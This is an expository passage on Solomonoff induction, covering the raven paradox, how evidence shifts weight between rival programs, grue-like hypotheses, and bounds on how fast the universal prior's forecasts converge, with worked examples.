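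Leike and Hutter found that Solomonoff induction avoids the paradox in another way, by violating Nicod's criterion. They use four symbols, which stand for black ravens, non-black ravens, black non-ravens and non-black non-ravens. The hypothesis "all ravens are black" is the set of sequences that contain no non-black raven. Equivalent wordings describe the same set, so they have the same probability.

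Each observation eliminates the programs that did not predict it. Under Leike and Hutter's criterion, the statement's probability falls when the observation eliminates a larger share of the weight on programs compatible with the statement than of the weight on programs that contradict it.

The simplest example assigns a weight of 1/2 to "non-black non-ravens forever", 1/4 to "black ravens forever", just under 1/4 to "one black raven, then non-black ravens forever", and the small remainder to an ordinary universal prior. This mixture is also a universal prior for some reference machine. At the start, "all ravens are black" has a probability of at least 75%. If the first observation is a black raven, it eliminates the hypothesis with weight 1/2, which was compatible with the statement, and the probability drops to just over 1/2.

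This example depends on a specially chosen machine, but Leike and Hutter also proved a result for all universal machines. On every computable sequence in which every raven is black, the probability that $M$ assigns to "all ravens are black" falls infinitely often, even if the sequence consists only of black ravens.

The cause is programs that stop printing. A program that prints 500 black ravens and then nothing never prints a non-black one, so it counts as compatible with the statement until the 501st observation eliminates it. A program that follows the sequence but prints a different symbol at step $t$ must specify $t$, which takes about $K(t)$ bits. Stopping at step $t$ can take far fewer. Leike and Hutter construct a program that, before printing the symbol for step $t$, searches for a description of $t$ shorter than $\log t$ bits. At the first $t$ without such a description, it searches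 forever and prints nothing more. The program only has to contain a starting number, and some starting numbers have very short descriptions. When an observation eliminates such programs, the weight compatible with the statement can shrink by a larger fraction than the weight against it.

The normalised prior gives zero probability to sequences that stop. If a computable sequence contains no non-black raven, then under this prior every observation after some point raises the probability that all ravens are black.

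Even the normalised prior can violate Nicod's criterion. Suppose a computable sequence contains no non-black ravens but shows something other than a black raven infinitely often. At some step where another object appears, a black raven would have lowered the probability that all ravens are black. It would have eliminated the simple programs that had predicted the data until then, so programs that print a non-black raven soon afterwards would make up a larger share of those that remain. When the observations are random draws from the three permitted symbols, Leike and Hutter's method does not settle whether the probability rises or falls. The answer may depend on the reference machine and on the draws.

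They blame Nicod's criterion for the conflict and cite an example by the statistician I. J. Good. One possible world has 100 black ravens and a million other birds. Another has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird drawn at random turns out to be a black raven, which is about ten times as likely in the second world. If the two worlds were equally probable before the draw, the probability that all ravens are black falls from 0.5 to 0.09.

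Good's example is a convincing reason to reject the criterion as a general rule. It justifies some falls in the probability that all ravens are black after a surprising black raven, but it does not explain why that probability falls infinitely often under $M$ when every observation is a black raven. Those infinitely many falls disappear with normalisation, so they reflect how the theory treats silent programs, not information about ravens.

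### What a complete theory has to include

A scientific theory usually concerns only a small part of what its users observe. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), the user gjm argues that a program accounting for all of a person's observations would seem to need a complete theory of physics, because people read physics papers. It would also seem to need at least as much intelligence as anyone that person meets, because people talk to one another.

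To predict the data from even a modest experiment, a program needs more than the bare theory. Suppose we compare two theories of heredity using a notebook of pea crosses. The bare rules for how traits pass to offspring take 200 bits in theory X and 230 in theory Y. Each program must also specify which plants the gardener crossed, how he recorded the results and how often he misjudged a pea. If these details take 5,000 bits in both programs, the weights are $2^{-5200}$ and $2^{-5230}$. The ratio is $2^{30}$, about a billion to one in favor of X, the same as for the bare rules alone.

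The same reasoning applies to everything else the observer sees, such as the weather on the day of the experiment. Any account of the weather can accompany either theory. If it adds the same number of bits to both and predicts the weather equally well with both, it does not change their ratio.

Hutter describes a formal way to include what the observer already knows. The machine receives a description $y$ of this knowledge on an extra input tape. A hypothesis $\nu$ then has weight $2^{-K(\nu \mid y)}$, where $K(\nu \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\nu$ that can also read $y$. If $y$ describes the gardener's methods, neither theory needs to describe them again. Alternatively, one can put $y$ before the observations and use $M$ as usual.

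The bits needed to describe the apparatus do not cancel when one theory also helps to describe it. For example, a theory of light may already contain the rules for lenses that a program needs to simulate the telescope. If a rival theory's laws are 30 bits shorter but it needs 400 extra bits for the telescope, its total program is 370 bits longer.

A hypothesis must assign probabilities to measurement errors, but it doesn't have to predict each error exactly. Noise cancels out when comparing two theories only if both need the same number of bits to encode it. Suppose the errors take an average of 3 bits per reading to encode under theory X and 4 under theory Y. Over a thousand readings, X saves 1,000 bits, far more than Y is likely to save by having shorter laws. Missing readings need their own symbol, and the hypothesis must predict when it appears.

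A program that simulates a whole universe generates much more than any one observer sees, so it also needs instructions for selecting that observer's data. Picking out a typical place among $2^{40}$, about a trillion, takes roughly 40 bits. Two theories that describe the same universe in different ways may both need the same number of bits for this, but a theory that implies a trillion times as many possible places may need 40 more. The difference is smaller if the observer's place has a short description. It is also smaller if many places yield the same observations, because the weights of the corresponding programs add up. With 1,024 such places, the difference falls to about 30 bits.

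### From human hypotheses to programs

These complications support a broader objection that theorems about programs give little reason to think one human explanation is more probable than another. People state hypotheses as sentences about genes, swans or other people's motives, and nobody has written one as a program that predicts every observation. Explaining how such a sentence corresponds to programs would require an account of how a limited mind represents a world that it is part of, and Solomonoff's theory does not contain one.

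The best reply is that comparing two explanations doesn't require a complete program for either. gjm proposes comparing rivals that explain the same part of our experience. If we have good reason to think that the shortest program for one is shorter than the shortest program for the other, we should prefer that explanation. For the pea crosses, this means estimating the 30-bit difference without writing out the other 5,000 bits. gjm admits that in many real cases it is unclear which program would be shorter, and that nobody can rule out an undiscovered shorter one. He considers the rule a promising heuristic, not an established truth.

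*Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction* gives an example where such estimates are feasible. A simulation of Mendel's laws produces nearly the same distribution of traits as real pea crosses. But there is little hope of reproducing the long-term course of evolution, because nobody can simulate the influence of the environment. For evolution, it is also hard to tell which parts of their description lengths two rival explanations share.

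A statement doesn't need its own program, but someone has to specify which observation sequences make it true. This was easy for Leike and Hutter because their alphabet has a symbol for a non-black raven. If the observations are pixels from a camera, "all ravens are black" has no definite probability until there is a rule for deciding which pixel patterns show a raven and which of those ravens are black. Different rules give different sets of sequences, and $M$ assigns each set a probability but does not determine which set the speaker meant.

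## How data shifts weight between rival programs

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of their likelihoods. If $P$ and $Q$ have prior weights $2^{-\ell_P}$ and $2^{-\ell_Q}$, and posterior weights $w(P\mid x)$ and $w(Q\mid x)$ after the data $x$, taking logarithms in base 2 gives

$$\log\frac{w(P\mid x)}{w(Q\mid x)} = (\ell_Q-\ell_P)+\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The first term is the difference in description length, which the data cannot change. The second term, the log likelihood ratio, is $Q$'s total log loss minus $P$'s. Each observation changes it by the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ gave that observation. If one hypothesis is 20 bits longer than its rival, its total log loss must therefore be 20 bits lower for the two to have equal posterior weight. The comparison requires only the two lengths and the two sets of forecasts,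 not $M(x)$, which no computer can calculate exactly.

### Rivals that make certain forecasts

In the earlier example, program A (10 bits) prints 1 forever, B (25 bits) prints a thousand 1s and then only 0s, and C (5 bits) copies its input and so behaves like a fair coin. Each 1 adds one bit to C's log loss and none to A's. After $n$ 1s, the log odds of A to C are $(5-10)+n$, so the odds are $2^{n-5}$. A and B both give the first thousand 1s a likelihood of 1, so the odds between them stay at $2^{15}$ in A's favor.

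| Data | A to C | A to B | B to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 32 | 32,768 to 1 | 1 to 1,048,576 |
| Five 1s | 1 to 1 | 32,768 to 1 | 1 to 32,768 |
| Twenty 1s | 32,768 to 1 | 32,768 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| A thousand 1s | $2^{995}$ to 1 | 32,768 to 1 | $2^{980}$ to 1 |
| A thousand 1s, then a 0 | A eliminated | A eliminated | $2^{981}$ to 1 |

Data can change the odds between two deterministic programs only by eliminating one of them. The bit after the thousandth 1 decides between A and B, because a 0 eliminates A and a 1 eliminates B.

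### Hypotheses fitted to the data

A program can also reduce its log loss by storing the data. Suppose a fair coin has produced a hundred results with no pattern. C gives them a likelihood of $2^{-100}$. A program that stores the results, prints them and then copies its input gives them a likelihood of 1, but it is 115 bits longer than C because it needs 100 bits to hold the results and, say, 15 more for the instruction to print them. The odds in favor of C start at $2^{115}$ to 1 and fall to $2^{15}$ to 1 after the hundred tosses. They stay there because the two programs make the same forecasts from the 101st toss on.

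Hutter uses this kind of penalty to answer the *problem of old evidence*, which is whether an already known fact can support a new theory. Astronomers had known for decades about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit when Einstein's general relativity explained it. Neither term of the odds formula depends on when anyone thought of a hypothesis. General relativity gets full credit for the anomaly because its program does not have to contain a description of it. A theory with the anomaly written in by hand needs a longer program and so receives a larger penalty. The answer works only if nobody chooses the reference machine with the data in mind, since the data could be stored in the machine instead of the program.

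### Rivals that give probabilities

When both hypotheses are uncertain about the next observation, each result shifts the odds a little, sometimes in the wrong direction. If the observations are independent and $P$ is their true source, $P$'s average gain per observation is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)},$$

where $a$ runs over the possible results. It is zero if the two hypotheses give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. As Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, notes, the law of large numbers implies that the actual average gain converges to this value with probability 1.

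Take a coin that lands heads with probability 0.75. Each head gains the correct hypothesis $\log(0.75/0.5) \approx 0.585$ bits on the fair-coin hypothesis, and each tail loses it one bit. The average gain is

$$0.75\times 0.585-0.25\times 1\approx 0.189 \text{ bits per toss.}$$

If the correct hypothesis is 20 bits longer than the fair-coin hypothesis, it needs about 106 tosses on average to reach even odds. The log odds then have a standard deviation of about 7 bits, so odds of a hundred to one in either direction are not unusual. After 400 tosses, the correct hypothesis leads by 55 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 14 bits, so the fair-coin hypothesis has almost no chance of still being ahead.

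Hypotheses that make similar predictions take much longer to separate. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.51, the correct hypothesis gains only about 0.00029 bits per toss over the fair-coin hypothesis and needs about 69,000 tosses to make up a 20-bit deficit.

Chance can put a false hypothesis $Q$ ahead of the true source $P$, but rarely by much. The expected value of $Q(x)/P(x)$ under $P$ is at most 1, because weighting each ratio by $P(x)$ leaves $Q(x)$, and these values sum to at most 1. So at any given time, the probability that the ratio is 1,000 or more is at most 1 in 1,000. Hutter proves the same limit for the probability that the ratio reaches 1,000 infinitely often.

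### Rivals that diverge later

In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to describe rivals like A and B. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every green emerald examined before that date fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two statements make different predictions about emeralds first examined later.

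If two programs make the same predictions until a certain date, their log likelihood ratio is zero until then, so the odds between them depend only on length. The grue-like program is longer because it has to specify when to switch predictions. On a reference machine with grue-like instructions built in, the odds could favor the grue-like program.

Many programs could switch at the next observation, and the forecast depends on their total weight. Hutter shows that after $n$ 1s, up to a constant factor,

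$$M(0\mid 1^n)\approx 2^{-K(n)}.$$

The lower bound uses the same construction as the earlier bound on the probability that $M$ loses, except that the added instruction prints a 0 after $n$ bits instead of stopping. The modified programs again have at least a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$ times the weight of the originals.

The upper bound uses the strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. None is a prefix of another, so the values $M(1^n0)$ for all $n$ add up to at most 1. A computer can also approximate these values from below, and any list of numbers with these two properties is bounded by a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$. Dividing by $M(1^n)$ gives the forecast and changes only the constant, because $M(1^n)$ never falls below A's weight of $2^{-10}$.

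After a sequence of $n$ 1s, Laplace's rule gives a 0 the probability $1/(n+2)$, which falls smoothly as $n$ grows. The universal prior $M$ usually gives a 0 a lower probability, but that probability rises when $n$ has a short description. Suppose that $2^{20}$ takes 12 bits to specify and a typical number of about that size takes 28. Ignoring constant factors, $M$ gives a 0 a probability of 1 in 4,096 after $2^{20}$ 1s and about 1 in 270 million after the typical number of 1s. Laplace's rule gives about 1 in a million in both cases.

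The probabilities that $M$ gives to a 0, including these peaks, can never add up to more than about 6.9 in this example, because A has a weight of $2^{-10}$. Under Laplace's rule, the probabilities of a 0 add up to about 13.4 over a million consecutive 1s, and the total grows without limit as the run continues.

Hutter admits that the peaks look odd but does not think they are absurd. He mentions the software failures that people expected on 1 January 2000, and natural processes that follow simple sequences, such as the doubling of cells in an early embryo. The software example is weak support because 2000 is a round number in the calendar, not in the count of observations since the data began. He argues more convincingly that observers seldom know exactly how long a sequence has been running, for example how many times the sun has risen, and that averaging over the possible lengths smooths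 out the peaks.

The lower bound holds after any data, not only after a run of 1s, so no regularity can reduce the probability of an exception below about $2^{-K(n)}$. The corresponding upper bound gets weaker as the shortest program for the data gets longer.

### Rivals that data never separate

Programs with identical output have a likelihood ratio of 1 on all possible data, so they keep their prior odds. In the earlier example with forty longer equivalents of A, A has one sixth of the total weight of the programs that print 1 forever, and no run of 1s will change that fraction.

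A rival can also lose weight relative to the true program at first and then lose no more. Suppose the true source is X, the 10-bit program that prints 1 forever. Its rival is the earlier 30-bit program that tosses a coin to choose between X and Y, where Y prints 1 and 0 alternately. The second observation eliminates Y and halves the likelihood of the coin-toss program, which from then on makes the same forecasts as X. The odds in favor of X start at $2^{20}$ to 1, rise to $2^{21}$ to 1 with that observation, and stay there.

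Sometimes two programs' forecasts differ forever, but the difference shrinks too fast for the data to rule out either program. Suppose the true source is a fair coin, and a rival gives heads a probability of $1/2+1/(4t)$ on toss $t$. This is 0.75 on the first toss, 0.625 on the second and 0.583 on the third. The fair coin's expected gains on these tosses are 0.208, 0.047 and 0.020 bits, and over infinitely many tosses they add up to only about a third of a bit. If the difference were $1/(4\sqrt{t})$ instead, the total expected gain would grow without limit and the rival's weight would tend to zero.

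Hutter proves that if $P$ is the true source, then with probability 1 a rival $Q$'s odds against $P$ tend to zero, or its forecasts *merge* with $P$'s, or both. Merging means that the largest difference between the probabilities the two hypotheses assign to any event in the remaining sequence tends to zero. A false rival can therefore keep a positive share of the weight only if its forecasts merge with those of the true source.

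The odds between two hypotheses can tend to zero even when their forecasts of the next observation converge. When a fair coin generates the data, the forecasts of Laplace's rule converge to 1/2. But the rule gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of heads of exactly 1/2, which the fair-coin hypothesis makes certain. The odds of the rule relative to the fair-coin hypothesis therefore tend to zero, although slowly. They have fallen by a factor of about 80 after 10,000 tosses with equal numbers of heads and tails, and by about 800 after a million.

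One cannot always know in advance which rival hypotheses the data will separate. In one of Hutter's examples, two hypotheses make the same predictions about everything that follows if the first observation is 1, but predict coins with different biases if it is 0. He thinks real processes can be like this too, because a single event such as an asteroid impact could irreversibly change the climate or the economy.

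### Predicting well without finding the true program

Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) point out in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* that if two hypotheses make almost identical predictions, it is almost impossible to identify the true one, but either will predict almost perfectly. They therefore study prediction instead of identification. The mixture's total expected prediction error has a finite bound whether or not its weight settles on one hypothesis.

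The hypothesis with the most weight may keep changing. Hutter describes a rival to the fair-coin hypothesis whose probability of heads alternates between slightly above and slightly below 1/2, by a shrinking amount. With a suitable pattern, the posterior odds converge to 1 to 1 but cross that value infinitely often. *Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales* (2014) constructs pairs of rivals that keep overtaking each other forever with probability as close to 1 as one likes. Someone who kept only the hypothesis with the most weight would have to keep switching, but their forecasts would still become accurate because the two rivals' predictions converge.

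The posterior concentrates on the true hypothesis only if the odds of every rival against it tend to zero. On a countable list, this happens with probability 1 exactly when, for each rival, some property of the infinite sequence has probability 1 under the truth and probability 0 under the rival. For two coins with different biases, the long-run frequency of heads is such a property. Hutter notes that the argument from average gains works for independent, identically distributed observations and extends to *stationary ergodic* sources, but essentially no further. The statistics of these sources do not change over time, and their long-run frequencies are the same in almost every sequence they produce.

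A list of deterministic programs with different infinite outputs also meets the condition, since each false program eventually makes a wrong forecast. Consider a list that contains A and, for every $m$, a program that prints $m$ 1s and then only 0s. However many 1s we see, infinitely many of these rivals remain, all with the same likelihood as A. But their total weight tends to zero because the weights on the list have a finite sum, so A's share tends to 1. There is no general limit on how many observations this takes, since a program with a high weight may switch very late.

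Likelihood alone would never single out A in this example. Brand and Hendrey (2019), in *A taxonomy of estimator consistency on discrete estimation problems*, show that choosing the hypothesis with the largest posterior weight finds the truth in the long run on every countable list where any method does. Choosing the hypothesis with the largest likelihood sometimes fails on such lists.

The full list of hypotheses in the universal prior does not meet the condition. For any two computable hypotheses X and Y, the list also contains their equal mixture, which assigns any data at least half the probability that X does. If X is true, the odds of this mixture against X can never fall below half their initial value, so X's share of the weight can never approach 1.

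Brand and Hendrey show that where the posterior does not concentrate on the truth, no other method can reliably find it either, so the failure is not a defect of Bayes' rule. For example, if the coin-toss program's coin selects X, the program prints exactly what X prints. A method that settles on X after seeing this sequence is right only if X, rather than the coin-toss program, was the source.

Concentration also depends on the true source being among the candidates. Legg and colleagues compare this assumption to Sherlock Holmes's situation, where he can rely on elimination because one of the people involved must be guilty. If the true source is missing, the weight can concentrate on a false hypothesis. For example, if the only candidates are a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability 0.75, but the true probability is 0.6, the fair coin gains an average of 0.049 bits per toss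 on the other and its share of the weight tends to 1.

### Theories with the same predictions

Philosophers call two theories *empirically equivalent* if they make the same predictions about every possible observation. Suppose one program simulates a universe, and another simulates the same universe plus a particle that interacts with nothing. If the particle makes the second program 40 bits longer and both programs print the same observations, the odds stay at $2^{40}$ to one, or about a trillion to one, in favor of the first.

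On a realist reading, these odds are a degree of belief about what exists. The extra particle very probably doesn't exist, and the only reason to think so is simplicity, since no observation could count for or against it. On an instrumentalist reading, the weights are only used to calculate forecasts, and the odds have no bearing on whether the particle exists. Rathmanner and Hutter come close to this view. They note that later research often overturns scientific models, and they argue that only the predictions matter for making decisions.

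Moving weight from one simulation to the other would not change $M$ or any of its forecasts, so theorems about the accuracy of those forecasts cannot justify one division of the weight over another. The realist also cannot treat the weights as frequencies. As Legg and colleagues point out, Bayesian methods do not usually assume that a random process draws the true hypothesis from the prior, so the prior expresses only belief. The realist needs a further premise, that the simpler of two accounts of the same observations is more likely to be true. The realist reading also requires hypotheses to be programs. If a hypothesis is instead the probability assignment that a program computes, the two simulations are a single hypothesis, and there are no odds between them.

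A realist can reply that nearly everyone accepts the same preference for simplicity as a reason to believe that emeralds are green and not grue, although both hypotheses fit the observations so far equally well. But the two hypotheses predict different colors for later emeralds, so later observations could show that the preference was mistaken, while no observation could show this in the case of the extra particle.

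The choice between X and the coin-toss program falls between these cases. Once the data begin with 11, the two programs make the same predictions for every later observation. Their predictions differed for the second observation, which could have been a 0 under the coin-toss program but not under X. X leads by 21 bits, of which 20 came from the prior and one from the data.

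## How fast the mixture's predictions become right

The mixture can predict well even if its weight never settles on the true program. Solomonoff's theorem of 1978 puts a limit on its errors. Suppose a computable measure $\mu$ generates the data, and write $x_{<t}$ for the bits before step $t$. At each step, take the difference between the probability that $M$ gives to a 1 and the true probability, and square it. The expected sum of these squares over the whole infinite sequence is finite:

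$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\Big[\big(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\tfrac12\,K(\mu)\ln 2+O(1).$$

Here $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over the data that $\mu$ generates, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that computes $\mu$. The $O(1)$ term is a constant that depends on the reference machine but not on $\mu$.

A sum of infinitely many squares can be finite only if the squares tend to zero, so $M$'s forecasts converge to the true ones with probability 1. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) explains how a single function can converge to every computable source. Different sources typically produce different sequences, so the right forecasts become easier to identify from the past data as it accumulates.

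### A proof in three steps

The first step is dominance. For every string $x$, $M(x)$ is at least $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$, up to a constant factor, so $\ln(\mu(x)/M(x))$ never exceeds $K(\mu)\ln 2$ by more than a constant. The same limit holds for the average over all strings of length $n$, weighted by their true probabilities:

$$D_n=\sum_{|x|=n}\mu(x)\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{M(x)}\;\le\;K(\mu)\ln 2+O(1).$$

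This average is the *relative entropy*, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here with natural logarithms. The limit does not grow with $n$.

The second step divides this total among the $n$ observations. Both $\mu(x)$ and $M(x)$ are products of $n$ forecasts, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum of $n$ terms. Let $p$ be the true probability of a 1 at step $t$, and let $q$ and $q'$ be the probabilities that $M$ gives to a 1 and a 0. Given the past, the expected value of the term for step $t$ is

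$$d_t=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{q'}.$$

Adding up the expected values of $d_t$ over the first $n$ steps gives exactly $D_n$. This is the *chain rule* for relative entropy.

The third step is the inequality $2(p-q)^2\le d_t$. Suppose first that $q'=1-q$. Both sides are then zero when $q=p$. As $q$ changes, the difference $d_t-2(p-q)^2$ has the derivative

$$(q-p)\left(\frac{1}{q(1-q)}-4\right).$$

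Since $q(1-q)$ is at most 1/4, the second factor is never negative. The difference therefore never decreases as $q$ moves away from $p$, so it cannot fall below zero. Because $M$ loses probability to programs that stop producing output, $q'$ may be smaller than $1-q$, but this only makes $d_t$ larger. Summing the inequality over all steps and dividing by 2 gives the theorem.

For example, if the true probability of heads is 3/4 and the forecast is 1/2, twice the squared error is 0.125 and $d_t$ is 0.131.

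The proof does not require weights based on program length. For any mixture that gives the true hypothesis a weight $w$, the expected squared errors add up to at most $\tfrac12\ln(1/w)$. In the first two-coin example, the biased coin had a weight of 0.2, so if it is the true source, the total is at most about 0.80. The first forecast, 0.55 instead of 0.75, contributes 0.04 to that total.

Hutter proves a version for any finite alphabet that uses squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. It implies that the ratio of $M$'s probability to the true probability tends to 1 for the symbols that occur. For other symbols the ratio can grow without limit. In one of his examples, the true probability of a 1 at step $t$ is $\tfrac12 t^{-3}$, and the only rival hypothesis assigns it $\tfrac12 t^{-2}$. The source never prints a 1 with probability 0.45. If the two hypotheses have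 equal prior weights, the mixture's probability for a 1 after about a thousand 0s is roughly 440 times too high. The error is only about 0.0000002, but an insurer who used the mixture to price cover against a 1 would charge about 440 times the right premium.

### How many errors the bound allows

For a source with $K(\mu)=100$, the expected squared errors add up to at most 34.7, ignoring the constant. Each error larger than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to this sum, so the expected number of such errors is at most 3,466. The probability of more than 346,600 such errors, a hundred times that bound, is at most 1%.

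The 2026 paper *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* expresses the same rate as a sample size. If a source has a description of $s$ bits, forecasts are accurate to within $\varepsilon$ on most steps once the number of observations is much larger than $s/\varepsilon^2$. For a 100-bit description and an accuracy of 0.1, $s/\varepsilon^2$ is 10,000.

The bound is stronger for a deterministic source. Let $\omega$ be a computable sequence, let $k$ be the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that computes it, and let the error at each step be 1 minus the probability that $M$ gave to the bit that came. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) gives the bound

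$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\big(1-M(\omega_t\mid\omega_{<t})\big)\;\le\;k\ln 2+O(1)$$

for $M$ without normalisation. The errors no longer need squaring. The proof uses the fact that $1-a$ is never more than $-\ln a$. The sum of the errors is therefore at most the total log loss in natural units, and dominance limits that loss to $k\ln 2$ plus a constant. The bound applies to sequences that are computable as a whole, not to the predictable bits of a partly random sequence.

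With $k=100$, the errors add up to at most 69.3, so at most 693 of them can be larger than 0.1. The number of wrong guesses is also limited if the predictor always guesses the more probable bit. When it guesses wrong, the actual bit had a probability of at most 1/2, so $M$'s probability for the sequence so far at least halves. As Leike notes, dominance limits how often this can happen, here to 100 times.

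| Length of the source's program | Random source: total expected squared error | Random source: expected number of errors above 0.1 | Deterministic source: total error | Deterministic source: errors above 0.1 | Deterministic source: wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 3.5 | 347 | 6.9 | 69 | 10 |
| 100 bits | 34.7 | 3,466 | 69.3 | 693 | 100 |
| 10,000 bits | 3,466 | 346,574 | 6,931 | 69,315 | 10,000 |

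All these figures are upper limits that leave out the constant.

If the source is random, even someone who knows it will guess wrong infinitely often, so it is useful to compare $M$'s errors with that person's. Write $L$ for $K(\mu)\ln 2$ and $E$ for the number of wrong guesses that person expects to make. Leike shows that guessing with $M$ adds at most $2L+2\sqrt{2LE}$ wrong guesses on average. Suppose a source with $K(\mu)=100$ always gives one of the two bits a probability of 3/4, but the more likely bit changes from step to step. In a million steps, someone who knows the source guesses wrong about 250,000 times, and using $M$ adds at most about 11,900 wrong guesses on average.

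This bound is far too pessimistic unless the true probabilities are close to 1/2, where a tiny error in the forecast can change the guess. Leike also proves that if the true probabilities always differ from 1/2 by at least $\varepsilon$, the excess is at most $L/\varepsilon$, which is only 277 here.

### When the errors occur

Hutter points out that a finite total does not determine when the errors occur. Program B from the earlier example shows how late they can be. It is 25 bits long and prints a thousand 1s, then 0s forever. Suppose B is the true source and A, B and C are the only programs. $M$'s log loss over the thousand 1s is about 10 bits. By then nearly all the weight is on A, which predicts another 1, so the first 0 has a probability of only 1 in 32,768 and adds 15 bits. The total is 25 bits, equal to B's length. The bound would be only slightly higher for the earlier variant that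 switches after $10^{1000000}$ 1s.

The errors also don't have to shrink steadily. Hutter corrects a textbook claim that the expected squared error falls faster than $1/t$. Suppose this error is $1/\sqrt t$ when $t$ is a cube (1, 8, 27 and so on) and zero otherwise. The errors over all steps add up to about 2.6, but at step one million, the cube of 100, the error is a thousand times $1/t$.

Leike describes $M$'s convergence as fast because the total error is finite, but also slow because, even for a computable sequence, $M$'s errors do not eventually stay below any computable function that tends to zero. This follows from the earlier result that $M$ always gives an exception after $n$ bits a probability of at least a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$. In a computable list of lengths that grows extremely fast, the $k$th length takes at most about $2\log k$ bits to specify, so the error there is at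 least a constant times $1/k^2$. For any proposed computable bound, we can choose lengths that grow fast enough for the bound to fall below this error.

For a complex source, even the total may be too large to be useful. Always forecasting 1/2 gives a squared error of at most 1/4 per step, so the theorem guarantees a smaller error only after about $1.4\,K(\mu)$ observations. Suppose a program stores a million patternless bits and prints them repeatedly. During the first million observations, $M$ can do little better than forecast 1/2, and its errors add up to about half a million. The bound for the whole sequence is about 693,000. $M$ will eventually detect the repetition, but the theorem isn't useful to someone with only half a million observations.

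Nobody can calculate the best bound in general, because $K(\mu)$ is incomputable. But the length of any known program for the source gives a valid bound. Finding a shorter program improves the bound without changing $M$'s forecasts.

### Forecasts of the whole future

Solomonoff's theorem concerns the next bit, but a similar result holds for events that depend on the entire remaining sequence. Two measures' forecasts merge if the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event tends to zero. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that the forecasts of a measure P merge with those of a measure Q, with probability 1 under Q, if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q.

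Dominance guarantees the condition, because $M$ gives every event at least a fixed fraction of its probability under $\mu$. $M$'s forecasts therefore merge with those of every computable measure. After enough data, $M$ gives nearly the right probability to "the next million bits contain more 1s than 0s" and to "the proportion of 1s tends to one half". Merging also explains the earlier result about "all ravens are black".

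The proof of Solomonoff's theorem suggests why merging occurs. The expected values of $d_t$ have a finite sum, so the part of the sum after step $t$ tends to zero as $t$ grows. By the chain rule, this remainder is the expected relative entropy between the two forecasts of everything after step $t$. When it is small, the two forecasts are unlikely to differ much on any event. The argument does not show how soon it becomes small.

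Accurate forecasts of the next bit are not enough for merging, as the earlier example of Laplace's rule and a fair coin shows. The rule achieves only what Leike calls *weak merging*, in which forecasts become accurate for any fixed number of bits ahead.

### Regret when no hypothesis is true

These results assume that a computable measure generates the data. Sterkenburg finds this assumption hard to evaluate because it amounts to claiming that nature is computable. He cites the statistician Mark Schervish, who joked that nature does not seem to have the same computational limits as statisticians.

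Another guarantee needs no assumption about the source. If $w_i$ is the weight of hypothesis $\nu_i$ in the mixture, then for every finite sequence $x$,

$$-\log M(x)-\big(-\log\nu_i(x)\big)\;\le\;-\log w_i.$$

The left side is $M$'s regret relative to $\nu_i$, and the inequality follows directly from dominance. The bound involves neither an expected value nor a true measure, so it holds even if an opponent who knows $M$ chooses the data. If $\nu_i$ has a weight of $2^{-100}$, $M$'s regret relative to it never exceeds 100 bits, which averages at most 0.0001 bits per observation over a million observations.

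Sterkenburg compares this with an argument by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove induction will succeed, but hoped to show that it succeeds whenever any method does. The regret bound supports a version of this claim limited to log loss and the methods in the mixture.

A mixture can predict almost as well as its best candidate and still give inaccurate forecasts. In an earlier example, the only candidates were a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability 0.75, while the true probability was 0.6. With equal prior weights, the mixture's total log loss is at most one bit more than the better candidate's. But the fair coin, which is the better candidate, has a log loss on average 0.029 bits per toss higher than that of the true probability, or about 290 bits over 10,000 tosses, and the mixture does little better.

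For any predictor, there is a sequence that it predicts badly. Leike describes a construction due to Shane Legg in which the next bit is always one that the predictor gave a probability of at most 1/2. On this sequence, $M$ loses at least one bit per observation. The regret bound still holds, because the fair coin also loses one bit per observation and $M$ can lose only a fixed number of bits more than the coin in total. The sequence cannot be computable, because $M$'s errors on computable sequences have a finite sum.

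Sterkenburg notes that a mixture's forecasts need not converge to the correct bits, even if those of some member do. Consider an equal mixture of Laplace's rule and a rule Q, and suppose every bit is a 1. Q gives a 1 probability 1 at every step except steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before, where it gives 1/2. The probability that Laplace's rule gives a 1 converges to 1. But just before step $2^{32}$, Laplace's rule has given the data a probability of $2^{-32}$, compared with 1/16 for Q. Nearly all the weight is therefore on Q, and the mixture's forecast at that step is close to 1/2. The same thing happens at every later exception, so the mixture's forecasts don't converge. Its total loss after step $2^{32}$ is still only about 6 bits, compared with 32 bits for Laplace's rule.

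The universal prior's predictions converge on this sequence because program A is one of its hypotheses. But Sterkenburg reports that for any two universal priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never come to agree.

### Coins with an incomputable bias

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability $r$, and no computer can calculate the digits of $r$. The coin's measure is then not computable, so Solomonoff's theorem does not apply to it. Leike notes that $M$'s forecasts do not merge with that measure.

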